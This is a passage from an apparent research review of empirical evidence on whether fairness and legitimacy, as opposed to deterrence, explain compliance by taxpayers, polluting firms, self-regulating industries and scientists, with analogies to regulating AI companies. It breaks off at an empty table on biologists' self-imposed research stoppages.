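In *A Letter from the Tax Office* (2006), the psychologist Michael Wenzel tested something closer to fair procedure. He worked with the Australian Taxation Office on two new versions of its reminder to businesses that had missed a filing deadline. The standard reminder was short and mentioned penalties. In an "informational" version, the office also explained why it was writing, why it couldn't offer more specific help in a letter, and why it imposed penalties. In an "interpersonal" version, it assured taxpayers that it believed in their honesty, acknowledged that times could be difficult, and expressed regret for any stress.

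To check that people noticed the difference, Wenzel first asked 199 economics students to imagine they owned a small business and had received one of the letters. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated the standard letter 4.09, the informational one 4.54 and the interpersonal one 4.65. They also thought the new letters were less concise. In the field trial, the office randomly sent one of the three letters to each of 2,052 taxpayers who had failed to file on time. Both new letters got significantly more of them to file than the standard one did.

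This trial is probably the most direct evidence from tax that fair treatment changes what people do. The data come from official records, and because the letters were assigned at random, the result can't be explained by law-abiding people thinking better of the authorities. However, the new letters contained everything in the standard one, including the penalties, so the trial shows that courtesy and explanation can add to the effect of a threat, but not that they can replace it.

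*Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, Wenzel's more detailed paper on what appears to be the same trial, is much less encouraging. The office sent nine versions of the letter, each to 500 taxpayers, combining the three styles with different references to the rights in its Taxpayers' Charter. Wenzel calls the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent". Individuals did file more often after receiving either of the fairer styles. "Non-individual entities", which include companies, filed somewhat more often when the office promised them considerate treatment, but somewhat less often when it gave them both an explanation and a promise of explanations.

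If the two papers describe the same trial, the published article covers fewer than half of the taxpayers who got a letter. With nine letters and several outcomes, some differences would probably have looked significant by chance. The mixed results for organisations are especially relevant to AI companies, although the trial excluded large companies.

*Trying to Make a Good First Impression* reports another Australian trial, in which the tax office sent people who had never filed a return either a welcome letter or a standard letter about penalties and interest. The two letters had similar effects on compliance, perhaps because new taxpayers mostly needed someone to tell them what to do.

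Even Wenzel's letters cover only part of procedural justice. They were respectful and gave reasons, but they gave recipients no say, since a standard letter goes out before the recipient has said anything. They also could not make the office's decisions more accurate or easier to correct. A proper test would change how a tax office handles disputes and then follow taxpayers' returns for several years. For example, the office could let a random half of taxpayers put their case to an official before it issues a penalty.

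### Income that someone else reports

A Danish experiment suggests that both fairness and threats may matter less than whether people have a chance to cheat. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

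*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* separates income that only the taxpayer reports from income that a third party also reports to the tax authority, as an employer does with wages. The working-paper version estimates that people evaded tax on 0.3% of third-party-reported income and 37% of self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income. These figures imply that people evaded tax on about 2% of all income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the evasion came from the 5% that only taxpayers reported.

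The NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* reports the researchers' conclusion that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. In the deterrence model, the probability of detection, *p*, is close to one for wages because the tax authority can compare the worker's return with the employer's report. Employees therefore report their wages accurately whether or not they would be willing to cheat, so Denmark's low overall evasion doesn't show that its taxpayers are exceptionally conscientious.

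The threat of audit worked where people had income to hide. Audited taxpayers self-reported substantially more income the following year, presumably because they now thought the tax authority was more likely to catch them. Letters threatening an audit also increased self-reported income, and did so more when the authority stated a higher probability of an audit.

The experiment shows that a high compliance rate is poor evidence of legitimacy unless people had a real opportunity to break the rule. It doesn't prove that conscience is absent. People still declared most of their self-reported income, although the risk of an audit may account for some of that, and auditors don't find all undeclared income. The experiment also didn't vary how fairly the authority treated people.

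Rules that depend on a firm's own disclosures therefore have the same weakness as taxes on self-reported income. Suppose a law requires an AI company to report dangerous behaviour that it finds while testing a model. The regulator can see whether a report arrived but not whether the company left anything out, so it has to rely on inspections, penalties for concealment, whistleblowers or the company's good faith.

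Third-party reporting could replace some of that trust. Cloud providers could tell a regulator about very large training runs, and independent evaluators could send it their test results directly. But wage reporting works well partly because most employers have little to gain by lying on a worker's behalf. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for money or access to its models has more reason to be lenient, and no outsider can report on a test the company never disclosed.

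### Cooperation with large companies

The closest tax parallel to the position of frontier AI companies is cooperative compliance, in which a tax authority and a large company agree to work together. The two deal with each other year after year. The rules are technical, it is often unclear how they apply to a new transaction, and the company knows far more about its own affairs than the authority does. An AI regulator would be in much the same position with the handful of companies that develop the most capable models.

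The Netherlands began its programme, called horizontal monitoring, in 2005. A company signs an agreement with the tax authority in which both commit to trust, mutual understanding and transparency. The company is expected to disclose its tax risks early and maintain good internal controls. In return, the authority quickly answers questions about how it will treat a transaction. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Promotion of tax compliance*, the authority could then check compliant companies much less and concentrate traditional enforcement on the rest.

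De Widt and Oats (2017) explain in *Risk assessment in a CC context* that British tax officials assess each company's risk against a standard list of criteria, while Dutch companies largely assess their own. The Dutch arrangement is more like a safety framework, in which an AI company describes how it will find and control the risks of its own models.

These programmes are popular, but it is less clear whether they increase compliance. *Dutch Horizontal Monitoring* (2017) reports that both companies and officials moved from a "them and us" attitude towards cooperation. Better relations do not necessarily make tax returns more accurate, however. *A Tailor-Made Approach to Fiscal Supervision* recounts that the Dutch government set up an independent committee to evaluate the programme in 2011. But *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) says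 that governments adopted cooperative programmes without thoroughly assessing their effects on compliance or revenue.

Siglé and colleagues, three of whom worked for the Dutch tax authority, tried to fill this gap. They surveyed the people responsible for tax at large Dutch businesses. The authority then audited those businesses for the study, whereas it normally picks businesses that look suspicious. The researchers had complete data for 169 businesses. Auditors found errors in the business's favour in 57% of the value added tax returns and 59% of the corporate income tax returns.

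Managers who thought the authority treated them fairly reported much better working relationships with it (path coefficient 0.62). In the researchers' model, a better relationship went with smaller corrections to corporate income tax but made no significant difference to corrections to value added tax. But once the model took the working relationship into account, companies that thought the authority was fairer had *larger* corrections to their corporate income tax. Siglé and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

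The simple correlations, which leave the other factors out, suggest one. A positive number in the table means larger corrections, and so worse compliance.

| Company's characteristic | Simple correlation with corporate income tax corrections | Path coefficient in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the authority is fair | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Has a good working relationship with it | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| Has signed a horizontal monitoring agreement | −0.12 | −0.12 |
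| Has good internal tax controls | −0.04 | −0.02 |

None of the simple correlations is statistically significant. Perceived fairness and the working relationship have a correlation of 0.61, and a model that includes two measures this similar can give them large and opposite effects even if neither has much connection with the outcome. The benefit of fairness through the working relationship is 0.62 × −0.27, or about −0.17. Adding the direct effect of 0.29 gives a total of 0.12, which is slightly in the wrong direction. The safest reading is that companies that thought the authority was fair got on better with it but did not file noticeably more accurate returns.

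Signing a formal agreement had no significant effect on compliance either. Siglé and colleagues note that companies that signed also reported fairer treatment, more openness and better relationships, so any benefit of signing may have appeared in the model as an effect of those factors. That is possible, but the simple correlation between signing and compliance is also weak. The study looked at companies at only one point in time, and companies that were already cooperative may have been more willing to sign. The typical business in the sample was also far smaller than a frontier AI company, with a yearly turnover of between €25 million and €50 million.

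If the contrast between the two taxes is real, a plausible explanation is that a good relationship with the tax authority influences only the decisions of the people who take part in it. Senior managers and outside advisers usually decide how to file corporate income tax, and they are the people who deal with the authority. Junior staff and automated systems handle most value added tax. An AI company could have the same problem if its policy staff respected a regulator whom the engineers running its safety tests had never met.

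Companies with good internal controls had fewer corrections to both taxes, but not smaller ones. Siglé and colleagues think controls mainly prevent honest mistakes, which tend to be numerous and small, and do little to prevent deliberate avoidance. They also suggest that companies with good controls may be better at hiding deliberate avoidance. Familiarity with the regulator could also help them hide it. They cite American research in which companies close to their regional tax office avoided tax more aggressively, perhaps because they knew more about how it chose and conducted audits.

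Companies also have a selfish reason to cooperate. A business that discloses a doubtful transaction early can find out how the tax authority will treat it, rather than discovering years later that it owes a large sum. *Cooperative compliance, tax control frameworks and perceived certainty about the tax position* reports two surveys of large Dutch organisations, with 669 and 271 responses, in which those that felt a greater need for certainty had better internal tax controls, as did those that attached more importance to compliance. An AI regulator could offer a similar bargain by telling a company before launch whether its planned tests would satisfy the rules. Companies might well accept, and be more open as a result, without seeing the regulator as any more legitimate.

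## Do companies follow environmental rules because they accept them?

Firms seem to obey environmental rules more often than fear of fines can explain. The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this puzzle in 1988. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the puzzle, firms comply much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues a firm when it sees a violation, and the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying.

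In the notation of the deterrence account, *g* is larger than *pf*, so *d*, the value of every other reason to comply, must make up the difference. Perceived legitimacy could be a large part of *d*, but economists and criminologists have found several explanations for compliance that don't depend on legitimacy.

### Explanations that do without legitimacy

Harrington's own explanation relies on regulators and firms dealing with each other repeatedly. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe it in their work on American paper mills, a regulator can greatly increase the long-run penalty for violations by classing firms as cooperative or non-cooperative and treating the two groups differently.

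Suppose complying costs a firm $100,000 a year, and the regulator can fine it at most $80,000. The regulator inspects firms on its strict list every year and fines those in violation. Firms on its lenient list have a 50% chance of being inspected each year, and those found in violation are not fined but are moved to the strict list. A firm on the strict list that passes its inspection moves back to the lenient list.

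A firm that stayed on the strict list and always broke the rule would pay $80,000 a year. Complying for one year costs $100,000 but moves the firm to the lenient list, where it can expect to break the rule for two years before an inspector catches it. That averages about $33,000 a year over the three years. So a firm that cares only about money will comply one year in three, even though complying always costs more than the fine.

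Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two inspection groups according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different model, in which the agency overlooks violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. For example, a regulator might ignore a late report from a company that has agreed to clean up its worst plant. In both models the firm is bargaining, which an outsider could easily mistake for respect for the rules.

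Managers may also overestimate the penalties. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) reviews surveys in which current and prospective managers thought the authorities were fairly likely to discover corporate crimes and expected costly sanctions.

Some firms do more than the law requires because they are afraid of breaking it by accident. *Violation of environmental regulations in Sweden* (Holstein and Gren, 2013) describes a study of Swedish pulp and paper mills, whose managers could not control everything their employees did. The mills kept their average emissions below the legal limit, which left a margin for mistakes.

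Penalties may explain more of firms' compliance than their average level suggests. Holstein and Gren also describe Norwegian data in which violations were fairly common among firms that faced lax enforcement but rare among those that faced harsh penalties. If enforcement varies this much, average penalties can look too low to explain average compliance even though each firm is responding to the penalty it faces.

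### Farmers and their inspectors

These explanations solve the puzzle without legitimacy, but legitimacy may still play a part. To find out, researchers have to ask the people who must comply. Winter and May (2001) did this in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, which studied Danish farmers subject to environmental rules on agriculture. They compared calculated motives, such as avoiding fines, with normative and social ones, and examined whether farmers knew the rules and could follow them.

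Normative and social motives influenced farmers' compliance as much as calculated ones. This is good evidence that farmers respond to more than penalties, but weaker evidence that perceived legitimacy affects compliance. Holstein and Gren explain that normative motives come from wanting to live up to one's own moral beliefs, which may include a duty to protect the environment as well as a duty to follow society's rules. Only the duty to follow rules resembles perceived legitimacy. A farmer who keeps manure out of a stream because he cares about the fish is acting on personal morality, the motive that mattered most in Tyler's Chicago survey. Social motives are about pleasing other people, such as neighbours and customers.

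Farmers' awareness of the rules also played a critical role, much as simpler letters did among Belgian taxpayers.

Winter and May found that a formal inspection style improved compliance up to a point, while coercion could backfire. This counts against the view that a friendly regulator gets the best results. Formality is compatible with fairness, because an inspector who follows the rules closely is more likely to treat every farm alike, and consistency is one of Leventhal's elements of procedural justice.

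An earlier study, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), found that the choices of the municipal agencies that employed the inspectors mattered more for compliance than the inspectors' styles. Agencies got more compliance by inspecting more often, concentrating on the most important items and using third parties. The study also found signs that agricultural organisations had captured the enforcement process, and so advised caution about cooperative styles. A captured regulator may be popular with the businesses it regulates because its enforcement is weak, in which case its popularity would not help the environment.

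*Compliance Motivations* (May, 2004) compared American homebuilders' sense of obligation to follow building codes with their fear of the consequences of breaking them, and found that obligation was important. But May's category of "affirmative" motives combines obligation with good intentions, as the Danish results do.

The most detailed attempt to separate these motives is *Symmetric and asymmetric motivations for compliance and violation*, for which Yan, van der Heijden and van Rooij interviewed 101 vegetable farmers in Hunan province, China, about two pesticide rules. They asked about eight possible motives, treating procedural justice and a general duty to obey as separate items, and then looked for combinations of motives that went with compliance or violation.

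One combination of views was linked to compliance when present and to violation when absent: moral support for the law, a belief that other farmers complied, and a judgement that complying was worth the cost. It did not include procedural justice or a general duty to obey. Fear of sanctions did not show this two-way pattern, so fear may deter one farmer from a violation even if a lack of fear does not explain another farmer's violation.

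Only 13% of the farmers said they used forbidden pesticides, but 59% said they harvested too soon after spraying. Their opinion of the authorities can't explain this gap, because the same farmers were reporting on two parts of the same regulation. More likely explanations are the cost of waiting to harvest, the difficulty of checking when a farmer last sprayed, and the habits of neighbours.

### A direct test on corporate managers

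A farmer can usually decide alone whether to follow a rule, but in larger businesses managers and professionals make that decision on someone else's behalf. In 2018, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues published *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, which they describe as the first study to test Tyler's theory empirically on corporate offending.

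The researchers bought a list of 7,292 people with environmental responsibilities in American organisations of all sizes, and wrote to them in late 2008 and early 2009. Of those whose letters could be delivered, 717 people, or about 12%, logged in to the survey. Each saw up to three short stories about a manager, with details that varied at random, such as whether the firm's profits were falling or whether it had fired someone for a similar act. Respondents gave the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would act as the manager did. Because most people answered more than once, the analysis covers 1,465 responses.

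Three of the stories described offences. In one, a manager ignored an environmental agency's order to comply with the law. In another, an employee disregarded the labelling rules for hazardous waste. In the third, a firm deliberately released a toxic substance into a local waterway at 200% above its permitted level. Two other stories described beyond-compliance behaviour, or doing more than a rule requires. One manager kept emissions 40% below the legal limit, and another voluntarily tightened security around toxic chemicals to protect them from terrorists.

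Rorie and colleagues measured legitimacy partly by asking respondents whether people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right. This is similar to the felt obligation to obey that researchers commonly measure in policing surveys. They measured procedural justice by asking how much respondents agreed that regulators should hear people's defence, treat similar cases alike, presume good faith, and leave people alone unless they have done something blameworthy.

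Most of these measures did not predict whether people were willing to offend. The table shows some of the results. A negative number means the factor made people less willing to commit the offence, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Ignoring an order | Releasing toxins | Mislabelling waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that people should obey laws they think wrong | −1.18* | −0.44 | −0.26 |
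| Belief that regulators should hear people's defence | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Perceived chance of legal penalties | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Perceived severity of legal penalties | 0.72 | −1.26* | −0.41 |
| Perceived chance of informal penalties, such as losing friends' respect | −1.02* | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| A supervisor asked for it | 0.81* | 0.08 | 0.73* |

Perceived legitimacy reduced respondents' willingness to commit only one offence, ignoring a compliance order. Respondents who believed that people should be free from intervention unless they have done something blameworthy were also less willing to ignore an order, but no less willing to commit the other offences. None of the legitimacy measures predicted doing more than the rules required. People who valued a hearing were slightly more willing to tighten security, but no more willing to cut pollution.

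Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness and legitimacy become important when managers deal directly with a regulator. An agency that issues an order already knows about the firm, but nobody may ever notice a mislabelled drum. If they are right, a regulator that hopes to benefit from its legitimacy should talk to companies often rather than rely on written rules and remote monitoring.

Another possible explanation is that the offences are wrong for different reasons. Releasing poison into a river is wrong whoever forbids it, so people who feel no duty to the EPA still have a reason not to do it. Ignoring an order is wrong mainly because an authority gave it, and Nagin and Telep's argument implies that legitimacy should matter more in such cases. Respondents were also more willing to ignore an order than to commit either of the other offences, which suggests that they had fewer other reasons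 not to. The waste-labelling result is some evidence against this explanation, since labelling is also a matter of rules, although mislabelled hazardous waste can also hurt people.

Either explanation may read too much into one result. Rorie and colleagues urge caution about their models for the separate offences because each included about 30 factors and had roughly 300 responses or fewer. With eight measures of legitimacy and fairness and three offences, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and they found three, all for the same offence.

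The study also measured how much respondents valued fair treatment, not how regulators had treated them. A manager can think regulators should listen whether or not any regulator has ever listened to them. The weak results for procedural justice are therefore little evidence against Tyler's claim that fair treatment leads to compliance. The weak results for legitimacy are more damaging, because the theory predicts that people who feel bound by laws they disagree with will break fewer of them.

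Deterrence did no better. The perceived chance of legal penalties had no significant effect on people's willingness to commit any of the offences, and the severity of the penalties mattered only for releasing toxins. When the story mentioned that the firm had fired someone for a similar act, people were *more* willing to ignore an order. Rorie and colleagues wonder whether professionals were reacting against rules that seemed too harsh, but this result too could be due to chance.

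A supervisor's wishes made more difference. People were more willing to ignore an order or mislabel waste when a supervisor in the story asked them to, and more willing to go beyond compliance when the supervisor asked for that. A junior manager's respect for the regulator may have little effect if the boss doesn't share it, so the effect of legitimacy may depend on who in the company believes in it.

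Five years earlier, an overlapping team, Simpson and colleagues, had reached a more favourable conclusion about penalties. They gave similar stories about two environmental offences to two groups of business managers, and found that the most effective controls were credible legal sanctions and the prospect that people who mattered to the manager within the firm would find out about the offence. Both surveys found that colleagues' opinions can restrain managers, but they differ on how much the law does. Both also rely on what managers said they would do in hypothetical situations.

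### What inspections and fines achieve

Inspection records and pollution data can show what firms do, but economists were slow to study them. In a review of the field, the economist Mark Cohen notes that a major 1992 survey of environmental economics gave less than two of its 57 pages to monitoring and enforcement, and that most of the research it covered assumed polluters would comply.

Later studies mostly found that inspections work. Holstein and Gren review studies in which American steel mills and pulp and paper mills complied better after inspections. In Quebec, even the threat of an inspection reduced pulp and paper mills' emissions. Simpson and colleagues cite Cohen's finding that US Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced oil spills. They also cite a review by Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack that found effects on both the inspected firms and others. But one of Simpson's earlier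 studies found little evidence that any kind of action under the Clean Water Act stopped firms from reoffending.

More frequent inspections seem to matter more than larger penalties. Holstein and Gren describe the effects of changing penalty levels as relatively small, and in the Coast Guard research the frequency of inspection mattered more than the severity of the sanction. Becker's theory allows for this if firms like risk. But besides raising the odds that a firm is caught, an inspector may explain a rule the manager had misunderstood, notice a faulty valve, or remind busy staff to check their equipment. Fear of punishment is therefore not the only possible reason inspections work. Awareness, which mattered to Danish farmers, may contribute as much, and fair treatment could also play a part, because an inspection is when a manager meets the regulator.

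Studies comparing inspection styles have had mixed results. According to Holstein and Gren, one study found that the more confrontational American approach produced higher compliance among pulp and paper mills than Canada's more cooperative one. Another found that cooperative enforcement improved compliance with erosion rules in North Carolina. The comparison between the United States and Canada is weak evidence, because the countries differ in many ways besides inspection style.

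For their own study, Holstein and Gren asked Swedish inspection authorities how many inspections they had made and how many violations there were between 2005 and 2007, and had them rate their own style. More inspections and a more formal style were associated with fewer violations in every category of firm, from nuclear plants to petrol stations. About a third of the authorities replied, and those that see themselves as strict may also count violations differently, so the result for style should be treated with more caution than the result for inspections.

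They also tested whether the general public's environmental attitudes and social capital, meaning trust and participation in organisations, made a difference. Both were associated with fewer violations, but only among large firms. If local people's concern for the environment restrains a paper mill but not a laundry, the likely reason is that people notice the mill. The mill would then be complying to protect its reputation, or perhaps because its workers come from the area and share that concern. Because the data describe the public and not managers, they don't show whether the mill's managers respect the inspectorate.

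### Pulp mills and their neighbours

Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied these outside pressures on pulp mills and argue that a mill has to satisfy the law, the market and the people around it. Holstein and Gren report that local governments, environmental activists and company culture were important in explaining why mills did more than the law required. Rorie and colleagues, who also draw on this research, emphasise managers' moral commitment to the environment and add that firms go beyond compliance because they expect stricter rules later.

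This research gives a fuller picture of companies than the deterrence account does, but very little of what it describes is perceived legitimacy. A manager with strong environmental values agrees with what the rule requires. A mill that fears a campaign by local activists is protecting its reputation, and one that expects a stricter law is preparing for a future penalty. Gunningham and his colleagues also found that enforcement matters, partly because it reassures compliant firms that their competitors aren't getting away with cheating.

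Companies can therefore exceed a legal standard without respecting the authority that set it. If the activists lose interest or the stricter law is never passed, the regulator's good reputation may not be enough to keep emissions down.

### Rules the industry wrote for itself

If acceptance were enough to make companies follow a rule, they should be most likely to follow rules they write themselves. The American chemical industry wrote its own in 1989, a set of codes called Responsible Care that covered pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who compared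 the codes of several trade associations, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. Each company set its own, much as an AI company does in a safety framework, and sent the association a yearly self-assessment of its progress, signed by the chief executive. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper.

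The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The association relied instead on meetings where companies that were doing well could embarrass and help those that weren't.

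King and Lenox studied the effects of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, at 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the EPA, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies with worse records for their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

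This does not show that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so members were also reducing their emissions, but no faster than companies that had not joined.

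In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the earlier study's data on plant output were unreliable, because a plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report its ratio to the previous year's production as 0.8, 8 or 80. They used employee numbers instead and followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also dealt with the problem that companies choose whether to join. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to sign up, but should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. For each plant, they therefore used the circumstances of the company's other plants to predict membership, then tested whether membership affected that plant's emissions. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants.

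The study found no reduction in pollution per employee at plants in the scheme. Its estimates range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise compared with similar plants outside the scheme, so any benefit was small. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher, which is more than the typical plant's reduction in a year.

Perhaps the companies had never really accepted the codes. King and Lenox suggest that some joined for the "smoke screen", because membership made good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. Nobody measured whether managers thought the association was entitled to set standards, so Responsible Care is not a direct test of perceived legitimacy. But members' own executives sat on the board that ran the scheme, which gave them more control than any regulator is likely to offer, and members still did not cut pollution faster than competitors outside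 it. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of the scheme, had already identified collective-action problems, which arise when every company benefits from the industry's good name but would rather leave the cost of protecting it to others.

From 2005, the association required members to have their systems certified by a third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One possible reason is that an auditor who checks whether a company has the right management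 practices can pass a plant that hasn't reduced its emissions.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the operators also set up a body to regulate themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged this body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It was backed by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so its operators had less to gain by cutting corners and probably cared more about their peers' opinion of them.

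## Do scientists follow research-ethics rules that they consider unfair?

Scientists resemble AI researchers more than drivers, taxpayers or farmers do. They train for years, choose much of their own work and care what their colleagues think of it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they follow the rules. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking scientists themselves. The rest comes from a few occasions when biologists agreed or were required to stop certain experiments.

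### What ethics boards can and can't see

Researchers at an American university are eligible for federal money for research on people only if the university sets up an institutional review board, as the American Association of University Professors explains. The board is a committee that can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable. It also manages compliance with federal regulations, which the introduction to *Regulating Human Research* calls a "less glamorous role", and a researcher may resent this work while respecting the board's judgments about risk.

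Breaches of research-ethics rules are usually undramatic. A psychologist might add ten questions to an approved survey without first asking permission. A doctor might call a study "quality improvement" because ethics boards don't normally review such work. According to Relias Media's *New Data on IRB Members' Perceptions of Violations*, 242 American academics named poor data storage and record keeping as the most common violations. These seem more likely to come from overwork than defiance.

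An ethics board reads the plan for a study but seldom watches the research, so it depends on what researchers tell it. The risk of losing a grant doesn't seem to worry scientists much when nobody is checking. The Scientist magazine describes a survey of more than 3,000 scientists with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Over the previous three years, 51.7% had not followed the rules of a grant and 36.1% had ignored minor laboratory safety rules.

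### Scientists who feel badly treated

The sociologist Brian Martinson and colleagues studied whether such behaviour is connected with organisational justice, meaning how fairly an organisation makes decisions about its members and shares out rewards. In 2006 they reported that scientists who felt unfairly treated were more likely to admit to misbehaviour. According to *Reflexive Behaviour* (Heuritsch, 2021), a later study of astronomers, the link was strongest among those whose careers were at stake, such as people just starting out.

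*The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (Martinson, Crain and colleagues, 2010) reports a second study, which used a questionnaire posted in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 randomly chosen academics in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading American universities. Respondents who thought their workplace was fair reported more "ideal" behaviour and less misbehaviour and misconduct.

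These findings are compatible with Tyler's theory but don't test it very directly, because the unfairness mostly concerns jobs, promotions, grants and peer review. A young scientist who leaves out awkward data after losing a promotion may be taking revenge or trying to keep up with rivals, without doubting anyone's right to forbid such omissions.

Later surveys suggest that the relationship between perceived unfairness and misconduct is small. Heuritsch received 3,509 responses from astronomers around the world and measured how fair they considered resource allocation, peer review, grants and telescope time. Only fairness over telescope time predicted how much misconduct they perceived in their field, and it explained about 2% of the variation. Pressure to publish explained nearly 19%. Astronomers under more pressure also felt less fairly treated in all four respects, so a study that left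 out pressure could mistake its effects for those of unfairness. However, Heuritsch asked about misconduct in the field as a whole, and people who feel unfairly treated may be quicker to suspect others.

*Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty* found a much larger effect in eastern Uganda, where academics who considered promotion decisions unreasonable had 4.5 times the odds of misconduct. But the survey covered only 70 people, and the margin of error for that figure runs from 1.3 to 15.

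The largest study, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024), analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. The researchers reported how often they had done eight things, from reviewing a paper carelessly to doing research without the required ethical approval. The study combined these answers into one score, so it can't show what predicts skipping ethical approval in particular.

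Researchers who were one standard deviation more committed to scientific norms, such as sharing findings openly, scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on questionable practices. Those who were one standard deviation more confident that their institution handled breaches properly scored 0.08 lower. That difference shrank to 0.05 when Brooker and Allum controlled for workplace collegiality and pressure to publish. Even the remaining difference may reflect deterrence rather than fairness, because the question covered whether the institution detected and punished breaches as well as whether it did so fairly.

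Less than 1% of the variation was between institutions. If fair institutions made their researchers behave much better, colleagues at the same institution should resemble each other more than that, although fairness can differ between departments. Researchers in industry scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on questionable practices than those in universities, so academic habits may not survive a move to a company.

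All these surveys rely on people to report misconduct, usually their own. *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, a ten-year Norwegian study, warns that people may hide misconduct even in anonymous surveys, and that the most honest people may be the most likely to reply. Comparisons between people would still be informative if everyone hid the same proportion of their misconduct. It would be a more serious problem if scientists who feel wronged admit misconduct more readily because they have an excuse, since unfairness would then appear to cause more misconduct than it does.

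### Do unfair boards provoke deceit?

The psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argue in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that overzealous ethics boards leave some researchers feeling unfairly treated, and that these researchers may respond with deception that the board will rarely detect. An overzealous board could therefore make participants less safe.

Spellecy and May (2012) describe researchers' complaints about consent forms so long that they hinder informed consent, and about ethics boards that redesign studies for reasons unrelated to safety. When several hospitals run the same trial, their boards may make different demands, which can prevent valid comparisons between sites. Spellecy and May argue that such inconsistency undermines the boards' legitimacy.

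Keith-Spiegel and Koocher followed up with an anonymous survey of investigators. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) reports that some admitted deceiving review boards they considered unjust. *Over-regulating can put subjects at risk* reports that researchers also ranked fair treatment by a board above its protection of participants. They may have taken that protection for granted.

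In the confessions, some researchers explain their deceit by saying the board was unfair, but this doesn't show that they would have told a fairer board the truth. Boards that seem unfair are often also slow, and a researcher who expects to wait six weeks for permission to change one question can avoid the wait by not reporting the change. In the notation of the deterrence account, a slow board raises *g*, the gain from violation, regardless of its effect on *d*.

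A vignette experiment could have separated the two. In a grant proposal listed by Grantome, Keith-Spiegel planned to ask people to judge an investigator's misconduct after an ethics board had treated the investigator either justly or unjustly. She predicted that people would sympathise more with the offender, and take the offence less seriously, when the board had been unjust. Published results are hard to find, and even if they supported her prediction, tolerating someone else's misconduct would not show a willingness to commit it.

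Later research has mostly measured what scientists think of boards. In *Performance of IRBs in China*, researchers gave the procedural justice of their own boards an average score of 5.79, against 6.23 for an ideal board, a gap that doesn't suggest strong discontent. *IRB Requirements and Review Processes* did ask American criminologists whether they complied before and after approval, but notes that little quantitative research of this kind exists. A more basic problem is that sixteen of the studies covered in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions without defining either term. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's argument therefore remains plausible but largely untested.

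### Rules that biologists made for themselves

Like the chemical companies behind Responsible Care, biologists have made rules for themselves. They have twice voluntarily stopped work they thought might be dangerous, and the American government has since imposed other stoppages.

| Rule | Who made it | What enforced it | Did scientists follow it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
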